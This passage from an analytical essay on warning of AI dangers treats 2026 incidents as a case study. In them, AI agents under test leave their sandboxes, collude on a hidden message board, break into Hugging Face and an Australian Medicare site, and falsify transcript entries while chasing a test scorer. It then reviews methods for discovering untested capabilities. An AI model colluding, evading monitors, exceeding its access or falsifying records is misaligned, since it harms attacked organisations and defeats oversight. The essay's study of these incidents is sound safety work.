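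For this reason, the CIA's training aid, which draws on more than two dozen surprises between 1939 and 2010, recommends paying attention to isolated anomalies. It also suggests regular "stability audits", in which analysts question their assumptions about a system that seems secure, and premortems, in which they suppose that their current view is wrong and work out why. For sweeping changes that build up over years, it relies more on outside opinions and on discussion among experts from different fields. The central bank's analysts might hold a premortem by supposing that agents have caused a crisis even though transfers never bunched. Someone might then suggest that the agents had all refused to lend to the same kind of customer, which the analysts could write up as a new scenario.

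## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 as a test of warning

In the weeks before July 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed several isolated anomalies of the kind the CIA advises its analysts to follow up. Some agents had reached the internet when they should not have been able to, and agents that should have worked alone were exchanging messages. On 11 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Other developers' agents also entered real systems without permission that year. Investigators have since dated many of the events, so researchers can compare what people knew with what they did.

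### Who knew, and when

"By" in the table marks the latest possible date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| A Gemini model entered the systems of three companies | May | By September | September |
| OpenAI agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet against the rules | 8 to 26 May | One team saw part of it around 26 May | 5 August, in a public talk |
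| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare site | 19 June (18 June in the United States) | By 12 August | Site's operator: email on 10 September. Prime minister's office: 19 September |
| OpenAI agents under test took control of part of the company's own research systems | 26 June to 5 July | In part on 27 June, more fully on 5 July | By 26 August |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 20 July. Public: 21 July |

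Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, according to Sibenco. In one case, code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, as SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reported.

In the Medicare case, news of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into a government statistics site. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, following a review of billions of past runs. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. It took another 29 days to write to the agency that runs the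 site, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that.

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence agency, published a notice for Australian businesses and government bodies about the Hugging Face case. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government site five weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not report it until almost seven weeks after the notice.

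The table is incomplete. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that Meta had also found its AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. In the California lawsuit, which dates from 16 November, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that, by the state's count, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. Losing control of an agent does not mean that it attacked anyone successfully, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

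### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

METR and Redwood Research, a research group that studies how to control AI systems, sent three people to OpenAI to examine what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 26 August 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the board beforehand. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning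 that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part for that reason, according to a passage quoted under the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. If there were at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% used it, and a random check of ten would more likely than not have missed the behaviour.

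Investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted the solutions to their test, and OpenAI's report describes a similar motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as set. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers the scorer expected. They then spent days looking for a way to make those answers look legitimate, because they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, as ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* observes.

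On either account, the agents were trying to get a good score, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A monitor that looked only for hostile intent or copied answers could therefore have missed much of the preparation. The agents also tried to make their records misleading. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all small, although more extensive falsification would have been harder to find.

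Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

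Their remit is a bigger obstacle to judging the warning. OpenAI set the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The remit excluded the incidents during training in May and the quality of OpenAI's own response. The public account of what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

By that account, OpenAI learned nine days after the break-in began, and seven days after it ended, that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, as KQED reported, and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned to the company's internal systems, where they set off an alert on 19 July. While investigating the alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face login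 details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) highlighted this detail from OpenAI's public talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect them to the break-in.

### What existing evaluations had warned of

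OpenAI could already tell from existing cyber evaluations that its agents might be able to break into a company. It had rated leading models High for cyberattack capability, and other evaluators had measured rapid progress. People were surprised that agents under test acted on real systems, together and at scale.

A High rating requires safeguards only before release, so it would not have required any for these agents, which were in an internal test. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI offers customers an automatic reviewer but had not connected it to these tests. It later ran a sample of the transcripts through the reviewer, and in these preliminary experiments the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

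The scores also left out what agents could do together, because ExploitGym measures how well one agent does its assigned task. On the board, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores but gave the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time. This collusion, which Bova and colleagues had worried about, was in effect an elicitation method that the test was designed to exclude.

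There was better evidence that an agent might go beyond its task. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a long-standing problem that affects all current leading models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported in July that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies. Together with the cyber scores, this evidence could have supported a strategic warning that capable agents sometimes broke the rules to finish a task and were now good at breaking into computers.

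OpenAI had not turned that concern into a regular measurement. After the attack, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness of a released product, so testing only the product might have made research models look safer than they were. Agents were also more likely to explore their surroundings and join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

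OpenAI also looked back at a training run that had contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data that agents were not meant to share, had risen sharply. An indicator would have had to grade messages by seriousness to detect this change. OpenAI found the rise with methods it had improved after the attack, so it may not have been able to measure it as clearly during training.

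### Analysis, communication and response

Ikani's three dimensions help locate the failure. The grades below apply her five-point scale to the weeks before 11 July. They are judgements, and another reader could reasonably move each by a step.

Analysis partly succeeded and partly failed. OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alert on 27 June to agents in an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using an improvised message board. After a second alert on 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They understood the individual events fairly well, but nobody seems to have concluded that the agents might attack another organisation next.

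Communication was a significant failure. Around 26 May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. Six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI did tell the software's maker about a flaw on 6 July, which helped get it fixed but did not warn possible victims about the agents.

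In the Medicare case, which went worse, OpenAI sent its notice to an address for public reports of security flaws, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. In October, at a hearing covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI conceded to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short". The government's own rapid review led in November to proposals for compulsory reporting deadlines.

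OpenAI did act, but its response was also a significant failure. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, the company took the affected service offline, and over two days it closed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes this failure to respond well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes both signs that OpenAI missed and signs that it failed to act on.

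California's complaint also describes a later episode. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with nine days in July. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If the allegation is right, better monitoring had removed most of the delay in detection, but OpenAI still lacked an equally fast way to respond.

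### What pooled reports could have shown by 10 July

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has called it a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), a phrase that suggests the warning began with the attack. But OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

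Hindsight is a serious problem here, as it is with Pearl Harbor, because people who know the outcome can easily pick Wohlstetter's signals out of the noise. OpenAI's reviewers had billions of runs to search. Agents often cheat, usually in minor ways such as finding an answer on a public website, and in some tasks the developer wants a clever shortcut. On 8 May, one agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet. It would be unfair to expect anyone to have foreseen an attack by 700 agents from that attempt.

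A fair test uses only what people had noticed at the time. By 10 July, OpenAI's staff had seen the following:

- around 26 May, a message board and forbidden internet access;
- on 27 June, agents in a cyber test using a message board and probing the research network;
- on 5 July, agents in control of an internal service, after their activity had caused an outage.

Someone who had read all three reports could have inferred that the behaviour was probably not a fault in one test, because it had recurred in different runs over six weeks. It had also become more serious. Agents were passing useful information to one another, so one agent's success could help many others. If the same kind of test restarted, agents would probably look for another way out, and some might find one. That is a strategic warning, and the reports supported it without hindsight. They did not support a prediction that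 the target would be Hugging Face, that the attack would begin on 11 July or that hundreds of agents would take part.

The stored records also showed that agents in training had twice used Hugging Face's site without permission in May, first to look for a missing file. On 8 July, agents on the board were asking for test material hosted there. An investigator who searched the records for contact with outside organisations could have named Hugging Face as a likely target, which would have come close to a tactical warning, but someone had to think of making that search. The later May episode was useful as a sign because it showed where agents tended to look, though OpenAI has found no evidence that it was connected with the July attack.

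Pooling reports between companies would probably have added less by that date. Anthropic's models had been entering real systems since April, the Gemini case dated from May and the Medicare case from June. But a developer can share only what it has noticed, and OpenAI did not find the Medicare case until August. The incidents METR had been gathering would have helped more, by showing that the behaviour was not limited to one company.

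The objection from hindsight is also weaker against the claim that a precaution was justified than against the claim that the break-ins were predictable. OpenAI had already interrupted its tests when it took the service offline on 5 July, so keeping them stopped for another week would have done little harm beyond the delay. If a break-in was twenty times as harmful as that delay, a 5% chance of one would have justified waiting. A pause to fix known weaknesses might not have been enough, because the agents then found another one. The three reports were a stronger reason to watch the agents continuously and be able to stop them at once than to pause the tests.

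OpenAI told NPR that California was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that it was unusually careless. It is much weaker against the charge that the attack was foreseeable, unless the other labs identified the problem only afterwards, as the disclosure dates suggest some may have done. Timing also matters for the 80 alleged losses of control. If OpenAI's staff had noticed many of them before 10 July, there was far more evidence to pool than the three reports above. If most came to light in the reviews that followed the attack, the figure is better evidence of how little the company could see at the time. The dates of the incidents could therefore matter more to the dispute than their number, but the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents.

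## Tests that search beyond the list

A premortem finds a danger only if a participant thinks of it, so researchers have also looked for more systematic ways to find dangers that nobody has listed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for efficient ways to infer abilities that are rare or that a model suppresses. Four methods partly meet this need: tracking general scores, having one AI model invent tests for another, forecasting rare behaviour from small samples, and letting people explore a model freely.

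### General scores as a sentinel

If all abilities rose together, a jump in a general index would be a warning that untested abilities had jumped too. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). A single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human scores.

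To look for such a factor in AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put all the columns on the same scale. They then find the weighted sum of columns that captures the most variation between models. This sum would capture little more than 10% of the variation if ten benchmarks were unrelated, and 100% if one score determined all the others.

Most studies find a strong common factor, but the share of variance it explains varies. Ilić and Gignac reported 65.6% across 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a more varied set of benchmarks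 and reports only about half.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But it covered only 29 models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that comprehension was correlated with the other two. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in which models researchers test and to benchmark sets that are too narrow.

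Benchmarks that span many years rank models in much the same order partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Warning depends on whether a model that is unusually good for its date at the tested tasks is also unusually good at the untested ones. To check this, Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the common factor's share from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained.

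Even a high correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty. If two scores have correlation $r$, knowing one of them shrinks the typical error in a guess at the other to

$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

of its former size. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. At 0.68, about 73% of the error remains. (This is approximate, because the formula is for ordinary correlations and not for ranks.) Epoch's own index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the separate benchmarks, which would leave 44%, but Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks. It would probably do worse on an ability that it doesn't include.

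Whether a general index can warn of a sudden shift also depends on why scores rise together. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on many of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the prospects for warning are very different. In a contingent world, an ability that no customer asked for could stay weak for years, then leap when a developer trains for something close to it, while the index hardly moves.

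There is a little evidence for the contingent world. After Epoch removed the common factor, the next strongest pattern, which was only borderline significant, separated Anthropic's models from the rest. They were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matches what Anthropic was thought to prioritize. Krakauer found that the common factor's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% once models trained to reason at length appeared in late 2024, but the later figure is based on only four models.

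Another of Krakauer's results bears more directly on untested abilities. With four benchmarks, no new model shifted the direction of the common factor by more than 0.57 degrees. When he added a fifth, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's V3 shifted it by 6.4 degrees. The original four had barely registered this change in what models were good at. However, the size of the shift depends heavily on that one model.

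The index can overstate or understate a model's abilities. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that some models were up to 16.8 points less accurate on a narrower subset of its science questions than on the full bank, and concluded that general scientific skill overstates practical knowledge of hazards. An official who relied on the general score would get a false alarm. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

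Creativity may be a further gap. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured 83 models in six creative domains and found a common creativity factor, meaning that models that scored well in one domain tended to score well in the others. The factor remained after removing the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but this doesn't show how much of creativity is explained by reasoning.

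General scores are also a poor guide to conduct. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak link between a model's capability and how readily it chose unsafe actions. OpenAI therefore could not have learned from a better index that its agents were likely to leave their test environment in July 2026.

Still, monitoring the index takes little extra work, because the scores already exist. A sharp rise is a reason to look more widely. A steady index is poor evidence that nothing has changed, since GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on Epoch's trend when its ARC-AGI-3 score jumped.

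### Scales of ability and unfamiliar tasks

An average score doesn't show which tasks a model can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict this by describing tasks and models on the same scales. It introduces 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. An AI model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

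A new model's answers to the questions give it a level on each scale. In the simplest use, an evaluator compares these levels with the levels a task demands. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low.

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the predictor scores a question the model gets right higher than one it gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They compared the predictor with a language model finetuned for the same job and with a predictor that used only a numerical summary of the words in each question.

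| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Finetuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The result for new benchmarks is the most relevant to an untested domain. With an AUROC of 0.75, the predictor is wrong about one pair in four, so it is useful for deciding where to look but much too weak for declaring a model safe. AUROC on new benchmarks also fell more for the stronger model, from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, compared with 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attributed part of the loss to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models often succeeded even at level 5, so the scales could not show where they would begin to fail. The paper proposed a second set of rubrics to extend the scales, and models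 have improved a great deal since it came out in March 2025.

Someone still has to name the danger, but the method could make each idea much less work to check. Suppose a bank's fraud team worries that a model could win a pensioner's trust over several weeks. The team could write 50 sample tasks, have a model rate their demands, and compare the ratings with each new release's profile without running the tasks. It could do the same for a hundred other ideas and run full tests on the few that looked feasible. Most of the work is putting each new model through the questions, since training the predictor took about four seconds on a laptop processor. But single questions are very different from weeks of manipulation, and the scales measure what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do.

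### One model inventing tests for another

In the method of Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, nobody has to think of the tasks. One model, the "scientist", invents them for another, the "subject". The scientist works in a loop:

1. It reads a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks, which begins with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
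2. It proposes a new kind of task and writes the instructions and the scoring as computer code. It checks its own work for errors and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. A program marks answers that are plainly right or wrong, and a model acts as judge for the rest.
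5. The task goes into the archive, as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and as a failure if it consistently fails.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. After 5,000 rounds, it had produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and the interpretation of legal texts. It solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

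People recruited online then checked the results. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and their verdicts on the answers agreed well with the automatic scoring (F1 = 0.86). F1 combines the share of the scorer's passes that people also passed with the share of people's passes that the scorer found. The automatic scoring was slightly too lenient, and agreement was lower on the tasks that people rated very difficult. This lower agreement is a serious weakness for warning, because a dangerous new ability is likely to show up first on very difficult tasks. The recruits may have misjudged some answers to those tasks too.

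At about 10 cents per task, the 1,330 tasks would cost roughly $130, or about $500 if the price applies to every proposed task. A developer could afford to repeat the search for each new model. It could also rerun the archived tasks, as Lu and colleagues did with the much weaker Llama 3 8B. Staff could then start with the tasks that the previous model always failed and the new one always solves.

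The choice of scientist affects which tasks the search finds. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist ended with similar collections of tasks. When Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, with GPT-4o still the subject, it found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, many of them odder than GPT-4o's, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. They recommend using several scientists for this reason. Even after 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals were still new, so its search was far from finished.

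A scientist model told to look for interesting tasks may not find dangerous ones, and someone has to pick out the few that matter from thousands of harmless puzzles. The experiments also used single exchanges of text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tools, days of working time and one another's help, and a search would have had to supply all three to find what they could do. Lu and colleagues expected reasoning models to make much better scientists than the 2024 models they used. They present the method as a supplement to existing safety tests.

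### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Tests can also miss a behaviour because it is rare. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests, a test with 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, but a service with billions of requests will produce it every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk before anyone has seen the behaviour.

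A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a prompt that it nearly always refuses has some small probability of working. Testers can measure that probability for each prompt instead of recording only whether one attempt succeeded. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If $p_n$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, then for large $n$

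$$-\log p_n \approx c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Testers fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in their sample and extend the line.

In an invented example, a tester tries 1,000 prompts that ask for a poison recipe. The best prompt works 1% of the time, or $10^{-2}$, and the tenth best works 0.01% of the time, or $10^{-4}$. One prompt in 100 works at least as well as the tenth best, and one in 1,000 works as well as the best. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore halves the exponent, from $-4$ to $-2$, and under the formula each further factor of ten halves it again.

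| Number of prompts | Probability that the best one works | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-4}$, or 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-2}$, or 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | $10^{-1}$, or 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-0.5}$, or 32% | Forecast |

If the tester had taken one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one recipe would have been about 2%, and the model would have looked safe. On the same trend, users who sent 100,000 such prompts would get five or six recipes.

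Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. But the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled the whole distribution rather than just its extreme end.

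They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might use to turn a model into a sales or medical assistant. They then forecast how likely the model would be, under the worst of these instructions, to choose an answer that involved seeking power or resisting shutdown. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently on real tasks.

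The computation needed depends on how precisely testers can specify the behaviour. They can calculate the probability of one exact sentence from a single pass through the model, but to estimate the probability of any useful answer, however worded, they have to sample repeatedly. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. Even so, a prompt that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts will usually not produce it in 100. The researchers suggest reducing the work by dropping unpromising prompts early.

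This method can warn of failures that emerge as use grows, which ordinary capability tests cannot. A company that expected a hundred times as many users could estimate which rare failures would become common. But it has to specify the behaviour first, and the new users have to make the same kinds of request as the existing ones. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of request or test forecasts more than about a thousandfold beyond the sample. The growth from a small trial to billions of requests is much larger than that.

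### People who explore without a script

Users often find things that benchmarks miss by trying whatever occurs to them. Lu and colleagues mention the well-known discoveries that models could miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" and misjudge which of two decimals was larger. A developer can try to make such discoveries before release by letting a wide range of people, such as nurses, teachers, fraud investigators and teenagers' parents, use the model without telling them what to look for.

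Suppose each tester has a 2% chance of thinking of a particular misuse. The chance that at least one tester thinks of it is 18% with ten independent testers and 87% with 100. But if the 100 testers form ten groups, and everyone within a group thinks alike, the chance falls back to 18%. Adding nine people from other trades to a team of security engineers may therefore help more than adding 90 more security engineers.

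A bounty, which is a payment for each verified discovery, reaches more people and costs little if they find nothing. The testers look for what the bounty pays for. If a company pays only for ways around its biological safeguards, it will get a more thorough search of a danger already on its list. To find dangers that aren't on the list, it has to pay for reports of harms it didn't name and appoint someone to judge how serious they are. Giving many people access before release is also risky, because they might leak or misuse what they find.

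People can use structured imagination without access to the model. In *Cyber attacks?*, a September 2026 article that followed that year's break-ins, Blanchette and Vaast argued that AI companies should stop patching failures one at a time as they occur. They wanted companies to slow capability gains and use the time to build "anticipatory thinking" into testing and governance, to foresee unlikely failures with severe effects.

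One way to search beyond the list is to write down what a test assumes and ask what would follow if each assumption were false. For OpenAI's July test, the assumptions would have included "each agent works alone" and "no agent can reach the internet". OpenAI's staff had already seen both fail in other runs. An afternoon's discussion might have led them to ask what several hundred agents could do together online, though it might also have produced 30 false leads.

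The success rate of open-ended exploration is hard to estimate, because people remember the discoveries and forget the days when testers found nothing. Exploration is also hard to repeat. If different people explore each new model, a discovery may reflect a cleverer tester rather than a more capable model. A good use of exploration is therefore to supply ideas that evaluators can turn into regular tests.

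Outsiders may soon get more access. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to having independent evaluators inside their companies. This will widen the search only if the companies let the evaluators choose what to examine.

### Which surprises each method could reveal

The table applies the four methods to Langan Riekhof and Lin's six kinds of surprise. The entries are judgements based on how each method works, because none of the studies discussed here compared all four on the same set of surprises.

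| Kind of surprise | General scores and scales | Automated discovery | Rare-behaviour forecasting | Human exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of a new ability | In part, if it rises with the others | Yes, if a model can set and mark the task | No | In part, depending on who takes part |
| Timing | Yes, for broad progress | In part, if repeated for every model | In part, for failures that appear as use grows | Hardly |
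| Novel application | Only after someone describes it | In part | No | Yes |
| Diffusion and adoption | No | No | The effect of more requests, but not the growth itself | In part, as a scenario |
| Delayed secondary effects | No | No | No | Seldom |
| Compounding effects | No | Only with the right tools and other agents | No | In part |

Only human exploration has much chance of finding new applications, which Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect are among the more dangerous surprises. It also has the least measured evidence to support it. None of the four methods would do much to detect slow secondary effects, for which data on use and on people's health are more promising.

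The methods can also support one another. A nurse testing a model might notice that it encourages a patient to stop taking a medicine. A scientist model could turn her example into a few hundred variations, and the statistical forecast could estimate how often the behaviour would occur among ten million users. The nurse's contribution would be hard to replace, because the later steps need a behaviour to start from.

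### The searcher's idea of what matters

A sceptic can object that none of these searches really goes beyond the list, because each depends on its designer's idea of what matters. Someone chooses the benchmarks in an index and the 18 scales that describe a task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied different standards for what makes a task interesting, and both standards came from training data and from the companies that built the models. Jones and colleagues have to name a behaviour before they can forecast it. A developer that invites outside experts decides which professions are relevant. Krakauer's fifth benchmark supports this objection, since the change showed up only after he had chosen to include the right kind of question.

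The objection is correct, but a search can still be useful if its assumptions differ from the list's. In the model of Bova and colleagues, testers are certain to miss a crossing in a domain that nobody tests. If a broad search detects danger at a rate of only 0.1 per level over the five levels above the threshold, the chance of a miss falls from 100% to $\exp(-0.5)$, or 61%. Three independent searches of that quality would lower it to 22%. If all three share the same blind spot, it stays at 61%, so the objection is a good reason to vary the searchers rather than to forgo searching.

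This objection applies more strongly to what people may conclude from a search that finds nothing. A company that has run thousands of invented tasks and consulted 100 experts will more easily believe that no serious danger remains, even though a 22% chance of a miss is still large. It should publish who searched, with what tools and for how long, just as it should describe the elicitation behind an ordinary test score.

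When a search finds something outside the list, staff have no threshold for deciding what to do next. The finding may not even reach the people who could act on it, as happened with the agents' message board at OpenAI.

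## Organisations that collect, challenge and deliver warnings

Someone who finds a danger outside the usual tests may have to argue against colleagues who think it unimportant, combine the finding with reports from elsewhere and take it to someone with the power to act. Intelligence services have had posts and units for this work since the 1970s, and governments and AI companies are now setting up their own.

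### A separate office for warning

In the 1970s, hardly anyone in American intelligence worked mainly on warning. *The DCI's Role in Warning and Crisis*, an internal CIA report, found only two national bodies clearly responsible for it: a jointly staffed team and a vacant special assistant's post. Ikani notes that the United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning from 1978 to 2011.

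The Director of Central Intelligence's *National Intelligence Warning* (1979) required the warning officer to watch for interpretations that differed from the prevailing one and judge whether any justified a warning. He chaired a working group of senior officials from the main agencies, and the intelligence officers for other subjects had to review possible threats in their fields at least once a month. Agencies had to give his staff relevant information from every source, though they could restrict the most sensitive material to him alone.

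Normally the officer recommended a warning and the director or his deputy decided whether to send it. When time was short, the officer could warn the president directly and inform the director at the same time, so a superior who disagreed could not block the warning.

The same directive said that every intelligence organisation remained responsible for detecting threats. That principle later became an argument against a separate office, because a specialist seems unnecessary if every analyst is a warning analyst. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) reports that two scholars of warning, Gentry and Gordon, criticise this arrangement, which they say American intelligence has relied on since abolishing the post.

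Proctor, a former warning analyst, thinks most analysts could learn to consider what is possible as well as what is probable, but he doubts that ordinary units would let them. Officials constantly ask for reports on current events, and some managers promote people for the number of reports they publish. Each unit also needs an agreed view, and the analysts who formed that view find it hard to challenge. His evidence is the literature, a workshop and conversations with 11 intelligence professionals. He did not compare how often each kind of organisation warned correctly.

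Proctor also expects difficulties with a specialist office, including disputes over jurisdiction. He thinks even a mixed system, in which a small office works with ordinary analysts, would often need more access to leaders than it is likely to get. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy proposed a small White House team with a deliberately vague mandate to look for emerging threats across all departments, but Proctor thinks it would face most of the same obstacles.

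Warning offices are also easy to cut when no recent failure is on people's minds. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* argues that many analytic reforms American agencies began in the 1970s disappeared, and that the agencies had to rediscover them after the attacks of 2001 and the Iraq War. The warning post ended in 2011. According to DVIDS's *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission*, the protests that spread from Tunisia to Egypt that winter had just convinced the Defense Intelligence Agency that it needed to reinvigorate its warning methods.

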